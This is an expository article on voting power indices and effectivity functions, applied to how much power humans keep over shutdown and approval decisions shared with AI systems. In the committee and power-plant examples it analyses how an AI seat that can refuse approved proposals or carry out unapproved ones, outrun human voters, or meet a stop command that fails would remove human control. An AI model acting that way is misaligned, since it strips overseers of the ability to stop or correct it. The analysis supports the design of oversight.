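# Voting power indices as graded measures of what coalitions can force, and of the power humans keep in decisions shared with AI

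## From yes-or-no ability to degrees of power

Voting power indices measure how far each member of a group can affect its decisions under a given rule. Researchers have applied them mostly to bodies whose members hold unequal votes or special rights, such as the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union and the UN Security Council. The two best known are the Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, and the Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. Both calculate a score for each member from a list of which groups of members can carry a decision together.

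The indices are calculated the same way whether or not the members are people. When humans share a decision with AI systems, we can therefore also ask what share of the power to force or stop it the humans hold. The mathematics of the indices is decades old and well worked out, but its application to humans and AI systems is recent and still mostly a proposal.

Knowing whether a group can force an outcome sometimes tells us too little about how much power its members have. Suppose an AI system runs a small power plant overseen by a shift lead and two technicians, and engineers have drawn up two designs for the emergency stop. Under the two-vote design, the plant shuts down when any two of the three people order it. Under the lead-only design, it shuts down only when the shift lead orders it. Under either design, the three people together can force a shutdown and the AI system cannot prevent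 it. But a technician who moved from a two-vote plant to a lead-only plant would lose all say in the shutdown. Logic and game theory can determine exactly whether the three people together can force a shutdown, and they can do the same for every smaller group. A power index adds up all those answers.

### Coalitions, winning and swings

In this literature, a coalition is any set of participants considered as acting together, from nobody to everybody. Its members need not have agreed on anything. Three people can form eight coalitions (nobody, three single people, three pairs, and all three), and each additional participant doubles the number.

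*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) opens with a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, where a proposal needs a simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the full council. The other four coalitions are losing. The member with 48 per cent needs one ally to pass a proposal, just as the member with 15 per cent does, despite having more than three times as many votes.

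A list of this kind, which marks each coalition as winning (1) or losing (0), is a simple game if adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Writers usually also require, as Napel does, that the empty coalition loses and the coalition of everybody wins. The list leaves out the voting weights, so different weights can give the same simple game. For example, votes of 48, 37 and 15 with just over 50 needed produce the same winning coalitions as votes of 1, 1 and 1 with 2 needed.

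A winning coalition in a vote is one example of a coalition that can force an outcome. A coalition can do this if it has a joint course of action that secures the outcome whatever the others do. Even if the 15 per cent member of Napel's council always happens to agree with the 48 per cent member, the 48 per cent member cannot force anything alone, because the other could stop agreeing. A coalition can block an outcome if the others cannot force it without that coalition's help. For example, if a safe needs two keys and two people hold one each, they can force it open together but not alone, and either can block the opening by withholding a key. If either key were enough, each keyholder could force the safe open and neither could block it.

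A participant has a swing when joining a losing coalition makes it a winning one. In Napel's council, the 15 per cent member has a swing when only the 48 per cent member is in favour and when only the 37 per cent member is. It has no swing when neither is in favour, because 15 per cent is not enough, or when both are, because they have already won. It therefore has swings in two of the four possible cases, and so does each of the other two members. If the weights were 51, 34 and 15, the largest member would win alone and the other two would have no swings. A participant without swings is usually called a null player or a dummy.

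The two plants also differ in when a technician has a swing. Under the two-vote design, a technician has one whenever exactly one of the other two people has ordered a shutdown, but never has one under the lead-only design.

### Forcing a range of outcomes

Classifying coalitions as winning or losing is enough when a decision has two outcomes. With three or more, a coalition may be able to limit the result to some of the options without being able to choose among them. Suppose two colleagues must decide whether to keep a server running, restart it or switch it off. The first strikes out one option, and the second picks one of the remaining two. The first colleague cannot force any single option, because the second makes the final choice, but can limit the result to any pair of options by striking out the third.

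The two colleagues are equal in what they can force, even though the second seems to have the better position. The second cannot force a switch-off either, because the first may strike out that option. But at least one of any two options will remain, and the second can pick it, so the second can also keep the result within any pair. Together, they can force any single option.

An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes within which that coalition can force the result to lie. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg brought the idea into social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, in 1982. For an ordinary yes-or-no vote, the function reduces to a simple game, in which the winning coalitions are those that can force a proposal through. Researchers have since defined power indices for effectivity functions with more than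 two outcomes, which raises some difficulties that the two-outcome case does not have.

Logicians write the same judgment as a formula. In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, [C]φ means that coalition C can force the outcome to satisfy the statement φ. If φ is "the plant has shut down" and C is the two technicians, then [C]φ is true under the two-vote design and false under the lead-only design. The formula ¬[D]φ, where D is everyone outside C and ¬ means "not", says that C can block φ. The logic also has rules for deriving one ability from another. For example, if C can force φ, E can force ψ, and the two coalitions have no member in common, then C and E together can force both φ and ψ. Since no coalition can force a contradiction, two coalitions with no common member cannot force opposite results. A computer can check these formulas against a description of a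 system, but each formula is either true or false, so measuring degrees of power requires counting.

### Where the indices came from

The two standard indices count swings differently. A participant's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition, one participant at a time, in which that participant makes the swing. A participant's Banzhaf measure is the share of all possible coalitions of the other participants that the participant would swing by joining.

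In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace worry about the gap between votes and power to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that if each state's representatives voted together, the large states would have more than their share of power in the House, and he tried to work out roughly how much more. But Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the 13 original delegations had voted as blocs, power would have been almost exactly proportional to votes.

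Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, gave the first scientific treatment of voting power while thinking about the newly founded United Nations and how nations of different sizes should vote in a world assembly. He assumed that all the other voters vote at random, each as likely to say yes as no, and defined a voter's power as the amount by which that voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. A voter with no influence is still on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose observed that the excess over one half always equals half the chance that the voter is decisive, which connects his definition to the counting of swings. Felsenthal and Machover report that mainstream work on voting power barely mentioned him until the late 1990s.

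Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik approached voting power through game theory. In 1953 Shapley published a general method for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players who produce them, and in 1954 he and Shubik applied it to simple games. Their readers did not know Penrose's work and credited them with inventing the measurement of voting power. For a long time afterwards, the measurement of voting power looked like a branch of bargaining theory.

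Banzhaf was a lawyer, and his interest was practical. The US Supreme Court had ruled in the early 1960s that each person's vote should be worth as much as any other's, as nearly as possible. Some local governments hoped to comply without redrawing districts by giving the representatives of larger places more votes. In a 1965 article, Banzhaf argued that this does not work because a representative's votes are not the same as their power. In doing so, he rediscovered the core of Penrose's measure. Napel lists Douglas Rae in 1969 and James Coleman in 1971 as further independent inventors.

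Banzhaf (1968) wrote in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* that voting power is "the ability to affect decisions through the process of voting", by which he meant the ability that the rules themselves confer. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little hope of affecting the result, but that is because of how the neighbours choose to vote. When an electoral system gives small counties extra weight, the inequality comes from the rules, and only that kind of inequality bears on whether the system is fair. Critics complained that Banzhaf counted only the rare, finely balanced votes, and he replied that one measures the strength of a rope at its breaking point. That is a good reply if the question is about rules, but it doesn't help anyone predict next week's vote, and Napel also says plainly that an index may be of little use for that.

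### Nassau County, with the right quota

Textbooks often introduce Banzhaf's measure with the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island. The board had six members, two of them from the large town of Hempstead, and their votes were 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2. In the version that the textbook chapter *Calculating Corruption* gives, a motion needed 58 of these 115 votes. Any two of the three members with the most votes have at least 59 together and win. One of those three with the help of all three smaller members has at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56 and loses. The top three therefore decide every outcome, and the votes of the other three members, including North Hempstead's 21, never affect it.

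The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong quota. Geiler (1968), the state trial court's opinion in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, described how the board voted. The county charter gave each place one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants, which after the 1960 census meant 36 votes for each Hempstead supervisor and 125 in all. The charter also forbade any one town to cast more than half of the total. In 1962 the county clerk therefore cut the two Hempstead supervisors to 31 votes each, following a method that the county attorney had laid down in 1937. The ten lost votes went to nobody else but still counted towards the total, so a majority remained 63 of 125, although the members could cast only 115 votes. Gibson (1970), the appeal ruling in the same case, confirms this by putting Hempstead's share of the board's vote at 49.6 per cent, which is 62 out of 125. Out of 115 it would have been nearly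 54 per cent.

Raising the quota by five votes changes the members' swing counts a good deal. For each member, the other five can form 32 coalitions, and the table shows in how many of these the member has a swing.

| Member | Votes | Swings if 58 votes are needed | Swings if 63 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, presiding supervisor | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Hempstead, second supervisor | 31 | 16 | 15 |
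| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Long Beach has three swings. One occurs when the two Hempstead supervisors are in favour, because together they have 62 votes, one short of the number needed, and Long Beach can make up the difference. The other two occur when just one of the Hempstead supervisors is in favour, along with Oyster Bay and Glen Cove, with 61 votes between them. So no member of the actual board was a dummy. Banzhaf's general point still holds after the correction, since North Hempstead had more than ten times the votes of Long Beach and only a little over twice the swings.

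The lawsuits also went differently from the account in *Calculating Corruption*, which says that Banzhaf won a series of them by showing that the three largest members held all the power. The plaintiffs in *Franklin v. Mandeville* were five county residents, and Geiler struck down the plan because Hempstead had well over half of the population but less than half of the votes. Banzhaf influenced the courts through a different case, *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, which concerned two counties in upstate New York. He filed a brief in it as an outside adviser, and in 1967 the state's highest court adopted his standard. In the ruling, which Spatt (1993) quotes at length in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, the judges held that a weighted voting plan would be invalid if it was "mathematically impossible" for some member ever to cast a decisive vote. They added that a member with 60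 per cent of the votes holds all of the power wherever a simple majority decides.

Nassau County then used computer analysis, as *Iannucci* required, and in 1972 the board adopted new weights of 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, with 71 votes needed out of 130. Spatt records the plaintiffs' complaint that this was a "warmed over version" of the plan the courts had already rejected. The two plans were more alike than the plaintiffs may have realized, because the winning coalitions, out of 64 possible, are exactly those of 1962. As before, the two Hempstead supervisors together fall one vote short and need any one other member, while a Hempstead supervisor with Oyster Bay needs either a third large member or both of the smallest. Since the simple game is the same, any index that works from it must give every member the same score as before.

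The Council of the European Economic Community in 1958 is a better example of a member with a vote but no swings. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each and Luxembourg 1, and a decision needed 12. As de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, Luxembourg's vote could never change a result. It would have mattered only if the other countries' votes in favour came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. With a quota of 11 or 13, the same single vote would have given Luxembourg some power.

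### The example committee

The example committee is invented and has five seats. Humans hold two (H1 and H2), and AI systems hold the other three (A1, A2 and A3). The members vote yes or no on proposals, and a proposal passes with at least three yes votes. The five members can form 32 coalitions. Under this rule, the 16 coalitions with three or more members win and the rest lose.

The voting rule treats all the seats alike, so each has the same number of swings. But the three AI seats together can force an approval without any human vote, while the two humans need at least one AI vote to do the same. The humans also cannot block an approval by themselves, because the three AI votes are enough to pass it.

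The human-consent rule adds the condition that at least one human must vote yes. This changes the status of only one of the 32 coalitions, the three AI seats alone, which goes from winning to losing. The humans together can now block any approval, but neither can do so alone, since the other may vote yes. As under the plain rule, the humans alone cannot force an approval.

That change alters every member's swings. When the three AI seats are in favour and both humans are against, H1 can now turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, whereas under the plain rule the coalition would already have won without H1. H2 gains a swing in the same way. Each AI seat loses one, because joining the other two AI seats no longer creates a winning coalition.

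The human-consent rule can also be written without mentioning humans. H1 and H2 get three votes each, each AI seat gets two, and a proposal needs seven votes to pass. The three AI seats together have only six votes, as do the two humans, so neither group can pass a proposal alone. Any three seats that include at least one human have seven or eight votes, which is enough. Napel makes the same observation about the UN Security Council, whose veto rule is equivalent, if one ignores abstentions, to seven votes for each permanent member, one for each of the others and a quota of 39. A reader who saw only the 3–3–2–2–2 weights and the quota would probably take the committee's rule for a slight tilt towards the humans, and might not notice that it gives them a joint veto.

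## Writing down which coalitions can force an outcome

The indices take a simple game as input, but most decision structures are not already described as one. A committee's rules may state how many votes a proposal needs, but whether someone can shut down a power plant also depends on who can reach which switch and what the others can do in response. To turn such facts into a simple game, one first works out the effectivity function, which lists what each coalition can force, and then picks out the coalitions that can force an outcome in one chosen set.

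An effectivity function comes from the actions open to each participant and the outcome that each combination of actions produces. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, writes E(C) for the family of outcome sets that coalition C can force. A set X belongs to it under this condition:

X ∈ E(C) if and only if C has a joint strategy s such that, for every joint strategy t of the others, o(s, t) ∈ X

Here o(s, t) is the outcome when C plays s and everyone else plays t.

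*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) considers two people, here called Ann and Ben, who each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, neither can force the shirts to match, because the other may pick a different colour. If Ben sees Ann's shirt before he chooses, he can force a match by copying her. Anyone filling in the table therefore has to know what each participant sees before acting, and processes with many steps need a separate method.

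Each target set X defines a simple game, with v_X(C) = 1 if coalition C can force X and 0 otherwise. The table gives these values for five targets when Ann and Ben dress at the same time.

| Target X | Nobody | Ann | Ben | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's shirt is white | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The shirts match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At least one shirt is white | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each shirt is white or blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
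| One shirt is green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann alone decides whether her shirt is white, but she needs Ben's cooperation to make their shirts match. A claim that someone holds half of the power is therefore incomplete without a stated outcome. The rows for "white or blue" and "green" do not describe simple games, because "white or blue" is certain and "green" is impossible.

### When v_X is a simple game

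A simple game must meet three requirements: adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, the coalition of all players wins, and the empty coalition loses. Each requirement follows from a property of the effectivity function or from the choice of X.

Wang proves the requirement about adding members using superadditivity, the property that two coalitions with no common member can combine their abilities. Suppose C can force X, and new participants join. The newcomers can at least force the set of all outcomes, because some outcome will occur whatever they do. Superadditivity then lets the enlarged coalition force the overlap of X with the set of all outcomes, which is X.

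Peleg gives an example that only appears to break this requirement. A taxi driver may smoke when alone in the car, but a passenger can stop him by objecting, so adding a passenger seems to take an ability away. The example changes who is in the car, whereas coalitions are drawn from a fixed list of people. With a passenger on board, the driver alone cannot force smoking, but the driver and the passenger together can, because the passenger can choose not to object. If a table breaks this requirement, whoever made it has probably confused who is present with who is cooperating.

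All the players together can force X if at least one combination of actions leads to X, since they choose all the actions. The empty coalition's only strategy is to do nothing. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini show in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* that the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that contain every reachable outcome. So v_X is a simple game exactly when X can happen and can also fail to happen.

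If X is unavoidable, every coalition wins, including the empty one, so nobody has a swing and every participant scores zero. Suppose an automatic cut-off that nobody can disable is certain to shut down the power plant tonight. Neither the people at the plant nor the AI system then has any power over whether it shuts down. The scores are also all zero if the plant has no working means of shutting down. A zero for the humans can therefore mean that the AI systems hold all the power or that nobody holds any. When nobody holds any, the Shapley–Shubik shares no longer sum to 1, and normalising the Banzhaf measures would mean dividing by zero.

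### Two separate coalitions that can force the same outcome

Suppose any one of the three people at the plant can press stop. The shift lead can force a shutdown alone, and so can the two technicians without the shift lead. This is consistent with superadditivity, which only prevents coalitions with no common member from forcing incompatible outcomes. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, notes that if two such coalitions can each force a single outcome, it must be the same one, presumably the status quo or some other default.

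Game theorists call a simple game proper if the players outside any winning coalition always form a losing one. The stop-button game is not proper. Some researchers exclude such games because, as *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) explains, a coalition and its complement could take turns changing the status quo. That worry is reasonable for a legislature where one group could pass a law and the rest could repeal it. It does not apply to a stop button, because pressing it again does not restart the plant, and restarting is a separate target with its own table.

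*Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), a survey of which voting procedures can give a committee stable results, assumes proper games throughout, so its theorems do not cover the stop button. It also counts a coalition as winning only if it can force every non-empty set of outcomes, which is much more than forcing one chosen X. In one of its examples, voters take turns striking out one option each until one is left. With three voters and four options, only all three together can force whichever option they choose, so they are the only winning coalition. But any one voter can force the result to lie within a given three options by striking out the fourth, and any two can force it to lie within a given pair.

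In *Decomposable Effectivity Functions*, Otten, Borm and colleagues (1995) describe the usual way to do the reverse and turn a simple game into an effectivity function. Winning coalitions can force anything, and losing coalitions can force only the set of all outcomes. A game that is not proper would then let two separate coalitions force opposite results. This problem does not arise for v_X, where winning means only being able to force X. Counting swings does not require a proper game either. At the plant with the stop button, each person has a swing in one of the four possible combinations of the other two people's choices, the one where neither presses.

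### When the table amounts to a weighted vote

Storcken (1997), in *Effectivity Functions and Simple Games*, associates a simple game with every effectivity function and proves that this game is weighted if the effectivity function is additive. A weighted game is one that votes and a quota can describe. Otten and colleagues define an additive function by giving each participant i a positive weight λ_i and each outcome a a positive resistance μ_a. The weights sum to 1, and so do the resistances. A coalition can force X if its total weight is greater than the total resistance of the outcomes outside X:

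v_X(C) = 1 if and only if Σ λ_i over the members of C > Σ μ_a over the outcomes outside X

So for any single target, v_X is also a weighted vote. The participants' weights are the same for every target, and only the quota changes. In the example of the three voters who strike out options, each voter has weight 1/3 and each option has resistance 1/4. To keep the result within three options, a coalition needs a weight of more than 1/4, so one voter is enough. Keeping it within two options requires more than 1/2, which takes two voters, and forcing a single option requires more than 3/4, which takes all three.

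Gurvich (2017), in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*, treats an effectivity function as a single 0-or-1 function whose variables include both the participants and the outcomes. An additive effectivity function is then again a weighted game, because a coalition C can force the outcome into a set X exactly when the weight of C plus the resistance of the outcomes in X exceeds 1.

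The converse fails, because v_X can be a weighted vote for every target even when the effectivity function is not additive. Suppose three members choose among three options by majority. For every target that can both happen and fail, two of the three votes are enough. If the function were additive, any two members would need more weight than the combined resistance of any two options. The remaining member would then have to weigh less than the resistance of each option. Since the smallest of the three resistances is at most 1/3, every member would weigh less than 1/3, and the weights could not sum to 1.

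Some simple games cannot be written as a single weighted vote, but *Importance in systems with interval decisions* notes that every simple game can be written as several weighted votes, all of which a coalition must win. The human-consent rule already has this form, although it can also be written as a single vote with weights 3–3–2–2–2.

A theorem also helps to catch mistakes in a table. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009), in *On effectivity functions of game forms*, state that some procedure produces a given effectivity function if and only if the function is superadditive and monotone, and they credit earlier constructive proofs to Moulin and Peleg. Suppose an analyst interviews the staff of a data centre and concludes that the operator alone can keep a server running and that the AI system alone can switch it off. No procedure could give both of them those abilities, so at least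 one entry is wrong. Goranko and colleagues found that a related theorem by Pauly fails for some structures with infinitely many outcomes, but this does not affect finite tables.

### Choices to make before filling in the table

The analyst first has to list the participants. The condition "whatever the others do" covers only the others on the list, so leaving someone out means assuming how they will behave. If a contractor can log in and cancel a shutdown, a table that omits the contractor will wrongly show that the staff can force a shutdown. Listing too many participants does less harm, because someone who cannot affect the outcome is a dummy, and adding a dummy does not change anyone else's Shapley–Shubik index or Banzhaf measure. A thermostat with a fixed setting has only one possible behaviour, so it belongs in the description of which actions lead to which outcomes rather than on the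 list.

AI systems make the table harder to draw up because copies of one model can fill several seats. Peleg describes the members of a society by parameters, such as their roles, and treats two members with the same parameters as symmetric, which means that swapping them changes nothing, though they are still two members. By the same reasoning, three AI seats are not a single participant just because copies of one model fill them. If the copies can act differently, for example because they receive different documents and instructions, the table should list them separately. If a single setting fixes all three votes, they are one participant with three votes, and whoever controls the setting may be the real participant. Copies that could disagree but seldom do should still be listed separately, and the scoring has to account for how often they agree.

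The next step is to specify the outcome. *The topology of simple games* (2025) describes a simple game as a choice between an alternative and the status quo, and people can easily pick the wrong alternative. "The committee approves the proposal" and "the proposal takes effect" are different outcomes if someone has to carry out the decision. The outcome may also need a deadline, since a shutdown an hour after the order could come too late.

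The opposite of X needs its own table, because a coalition that cannot force X may or may not be able to force its opposite. Wang calls a coalition "fully unable" if it can force neither, and suggests that a secure container for an AI system may need to make the system fully unable with respect to a breach. This standard is demanding because it also rules out a system that can guarantee that no breach occurs, but such a system might use that ability as leverage. Blocking is another ability and needs a separate score.

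Reducing an effectivity function to one target leaves out information. Karos and Peters (2018), in *Effectivity and power*, define indices on the whole function so that the issues at stake also count. The whole function still does not capture every right. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) gives the example of a right to be completely passive. Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes anyway, so the function is the same whether or not someone has that right.

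The analyst also has to know how the rule counts members who don't respond. If everyone can respond in time, this default may not affect the table. For example, if a five-member committee passes a proposal unless three members object, any three members can force it through by not objecting, just as they could with three yes votes under ordinary majority rule. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight is difficult when AI agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. Suppose the example committee uses the human-consent rule and closes each vote before the humans can respond. If silence counts as a no, no coalition can force an approval, and every seat scores zero. If silence counts as a yes, the proposal already has two human votes, and any single AI seat can force it through.

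Last, the analyst must decide whether the table records formal rights or technical means. Peleg's model allows only legal strategies, so it does not cover coups, and in his example a man with a duty to support his family cannot do so by stealing. Banzhaf also considered only formal rights, because he wanted to judge whether voting rules were fair. But *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that human authority over an AI system is effective only if human choices truly shape the outcome, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents. If an operator has the right to stop a system but the stop command does not work, the operator's entry is 1 in a table of rights and 0 in a table of means. Enforcement power depends on the table of means. Filling in both tables is still useful, because the entries that differ show where people have authority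 they cannot exercise, or where an AI system can do things it has no right to do.

### The table for the example committee

For the example committee, X is "the committee approves the proposal". We assume that all five members can vote in time, that each can vote either way, and that the committee's rules determine the result. Coalitions with the same make-up have the same entry, so five rows cover all 32 coalitions.

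| Coalition | Number of coalitions | Plain rule | Human-consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three seats | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| All three AI seats and no human | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One human and two AI seats | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both humans and one AI seat | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four or five seats | 6 | 1 | 1 |

One can reconstruct a simple game from an even shorter list, that of its minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left (Freixas and Kurz, 2011, *On α-roughly weighted games*). These are the ten groups of three seats under the plain rule, and the nine of those that include a human under the human-consent rule.

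Now suppose that A1 also runs the software that carries out approved proposals. The committee's rules don't change, and neither does the table for "the committee approves the proposal". But the members presumably care whether the proposal takes effect, and that now depends on A1 as well. The next table uses "the proposal takes effect" as the target under the human-consent rule. It compares three cases: A1 can only vote, A1 can also refuse to carry out an approved proposal, and A1 can do both and also carry out a proposal that the committee has not approved.

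| Coalition | Number of coalitions | A1 only votes | A1 can refuse | A1 can refuse or act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 alone or with one other seat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 with at least two others, including a human | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three or four seats without A1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At most two seats without A1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Winning coalitions** | | **15** | **10** | **16** |

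If A1 can refuse, five entries change from 1 to 0. For example, both humans together with A2 and A3 can still approve a proposal but can no longer make it take effect. If A1 can also act without approval, it doesn't need anyone else. Every other seat becomes a dummy, and the human-consent rule makes no difference to what anyone can force.

The plain rule gives the same entries except in the row for A1, A2 and A3, who win in all three columns, so the totals are 16, 11 and 16. We can't tell who has the power from the number of winning coalitions, because the committee has 16 both when A1 only votes, which gives all five seats equal power, and when A1 can do as it likes, which gives A1 all the power.

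Two technical changes would restore the original table under either rule. If either human can carry out an approved proposal by hand, and A1 cannot interfere, the five coalitions that lost their ability get it back, because each includes a human. To stop A1 from acting without approval, the committee would need a software lock that A1 cannot bypass and that opens only when a proposal has passed.

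## Choosing between the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

Once we know which coalitions can force an outcome, we can list every participant's swings. The Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf measure are both weighted counts of these swings, and they differ only in the weights. For participant i they are:

Shapley–Shubik index: φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Banzhaf measure: βᵢ = Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

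The symbol Σ means adding up one term for every coalition S of participants other than i, including the empty coalition. There are n participants, and S has s members. As before, v(S) is 1 if S wins and 0 if it loses, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The last bracket is therefore 1 if i has a swing at S and 0 if not. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! = 24, and 0! is defined as 1.

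The Shapley–Shubik weight of S is the share of all n! joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can join in s! orders before i, and the remaining n − s − 1 participants can join in (n − s − 1)! orders after i, so the weight is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. With five participants, the weight is 1/5 if S is empty or contains all four others, 1/20 if it has one or three members, and 1/30 if it has two. The Banzhaf weight is 1/16 in every case, because the four others can form 16 coalitions.

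### The example committee with five independent seats

Suppose all five seats of the example committee decide separately. Under the plain rule, a seat has a swing when exactly two of the other four are in favour, which can happen in six ways. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 6 × 1/30 = 1/5, and its Banzhaf measure is 6 × 1/16 = 3/8.

Under the human-consent rule, the humans and the AI systems have different swings. The table lists them for H1 and A1. H2 scores the same as H1, and A2 and A3 score the same as A1.

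| Seat | Pairs it can swing | Threes it can swing | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | H2 with any AI seat (3 pairs), any two AI seats (3 pairs) | A1, A2 and A3 | 6/30 + 1/20 = 1/4 | 7/16 |
| A1 | H1 with H2 (1 pair), either human with A2 or A3 (4 pairs) | None | 5/30 = 1/6 | 5/16 |

*A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games* (Freixas and Pons, 2019) uses the same game as an example. It gives normalised Banzhaf indices of 7/29 for two of the players and 5/29 for the other three. These match the swings counted here.

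The Shapley–Shubik indices sum to 1 under both rules, and the two humans' combined share rises from 2/5 under the plain rule to 1/2 under the human-consent rule. The Banzhaf measures sum to 30/16 under the plain rule and 29/16 under the human-consent rule. These sums can exceed 1 because several members can be decisive in the same vote. For example, when a proposal passes by three votes to two under the plain rule, any of the three who voted yes could have stopped it by voting no.

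By Penrose's result, H1's chance of being on the winning side when everyone votes at random is one half plus half its Banzhaf measure. That chance is 22/32 under the plain rule and 23/32 under the human-consent rule, so the extra condition puts H1 on the winning side in about one more vote out of every 32.

### Straffin's two voting models

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that each index is a member's chance of being decisive under a particular assumption about how members vote. Steffen (2002), in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power*, states both assumptions in terms of each member's probability of voting yes. Under the independence assumption, each member's probability is chosen separately for each proposal, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under the homogeneity assumption, all members share a single probability, chosen in the same way for each proposal.

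Independence gives the Banzhaf measure. Each member's probability of voting in favour is unknown but averages one half, so each vote is like a fair coin toss and every coalition of the others is equally likely to be the one in favour. Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, note, crediting Dennis Leech, that the probabilities don't have to be spread evenly as long as they average one half.

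The homogeneity assumption gives the Shapley–Shubik index. For a given t, the chance that, among the other voters, exactly the members of S vote yes is tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the Shapley–Shubik weight.

In the example committee, if the other four members vote by coin toss, exactly two of them vote yes in 6 cases out of 16, or 37.5% of the time. If they instead share an unknown inclination, the number of yes votes is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so exactly two vote yes only 20% of the time. Members who lean the same way produce lopsided votes more often, so one more vote changes the outcome less often.

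For a committee of humans and AI systems, independence would mean that we could not infer anything about the other votes from one member's vote. That might be roughly true if the AI members ran on different models and received different information. Homogeneity would mean that all five members judged proposals by the same standard, such as a shared safety checklist, and that proposals ranged from plainly acceptable to plainly unacceptable. Three copies of one model may well share an inclination that the humans do not. Straffin's approach also allows this mixed case, called partial homogeneity, in which members share an inclination only within their own group. Steffen models groups with opposite inclinations, such as a bank's customer advisers, who want to lend more, and its credit department, which wants to reduce risk.

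The Shapley–Shubik index is also often explained through a roll call, in which members vote in a random order and the pivotal member is the one whose vote settles the result, whether for or against. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, prove that the index equals the chance of being pivotal if and only if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two members leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Exchangeable votes may still depend on each other. If the AI seats approve proposals more readily than the humans do, the votes are not exchangeable, and H1's chance of being pivotal need not be 1/4.

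Researchers disagree about whether either assumption is neutral. Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity treats voters as "identical clones", which is information about the voters rather than the rule. They think only the Banzhaf measure is a priori, meaning that it depends only on the rule. Steffen replies that independence is also an assumption about behaviour, and that members may be known to share a standard before they vote. He has a point, because if 100 voters each tossed a coin, there would be between 40 and 60 yes votes more than 95 per cent of the time, and few real assemblies would match that. But if we only want to know what a rule makes possible, we have no reason to count one combination of votes more heavily than another, so the Banzhaf measure is a reasonable convention as long as we don't use it to predict votes.

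The choice of index can affect how an institution should be designed. Napel considers districts that each send one delegate to an assembly, and asks how much power each delegate should have for all citizens to have equal influence. If all citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, a delegate's Banzhaf measure should be proportional to the square root of the district's population. If people in the same district tend to think alike and the assembly chooses from a range of policies, the delegate's Shapley–Shubik index should be proportional to the population. The delegate of a district with four times as many people as another would therefore need twice the power under the first assumptions and four times the power under the second.

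The two indices usually rank members in the same order, and always do if a single weighted vote can describe the game. They can disagree when a decision has to pass two different bodies. Napel cites an example of Straffin's that we can recast as an approval process with two panels. One panel has four human reviewers, at least two of whom must agree. The other has four AI systems and needs three votes to approve, where the lead system has two votes and the others have one each. Each human has a Banzhaf measure of 12/64, compared with 11/64 for each ordinary AI system. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, at about 0.093 for each human and 0.105 for each ordinary AI system. A human can be decisive only when exactly one of the other three humans is in favour. If everyone shares the same inclination, the AI panel will probably reject a proposal with so little human support.

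### The axioms behind each index

A second way to compare the indices is by their axioms, the general properties that an index should have. Both satisfy these three:

- Null player: a participant who never has a swing scores zero.
- Symmetry: a score depends only on a participant's role in the game, so relabelling the participants just relabels the scores.
- Transfer: for any two games v and w with the same participants, a participant's scores in v and w have the same sum as their scores in two combined games. In one combined game a coalition wins if it wins in v or w, and in the other it must win in both.

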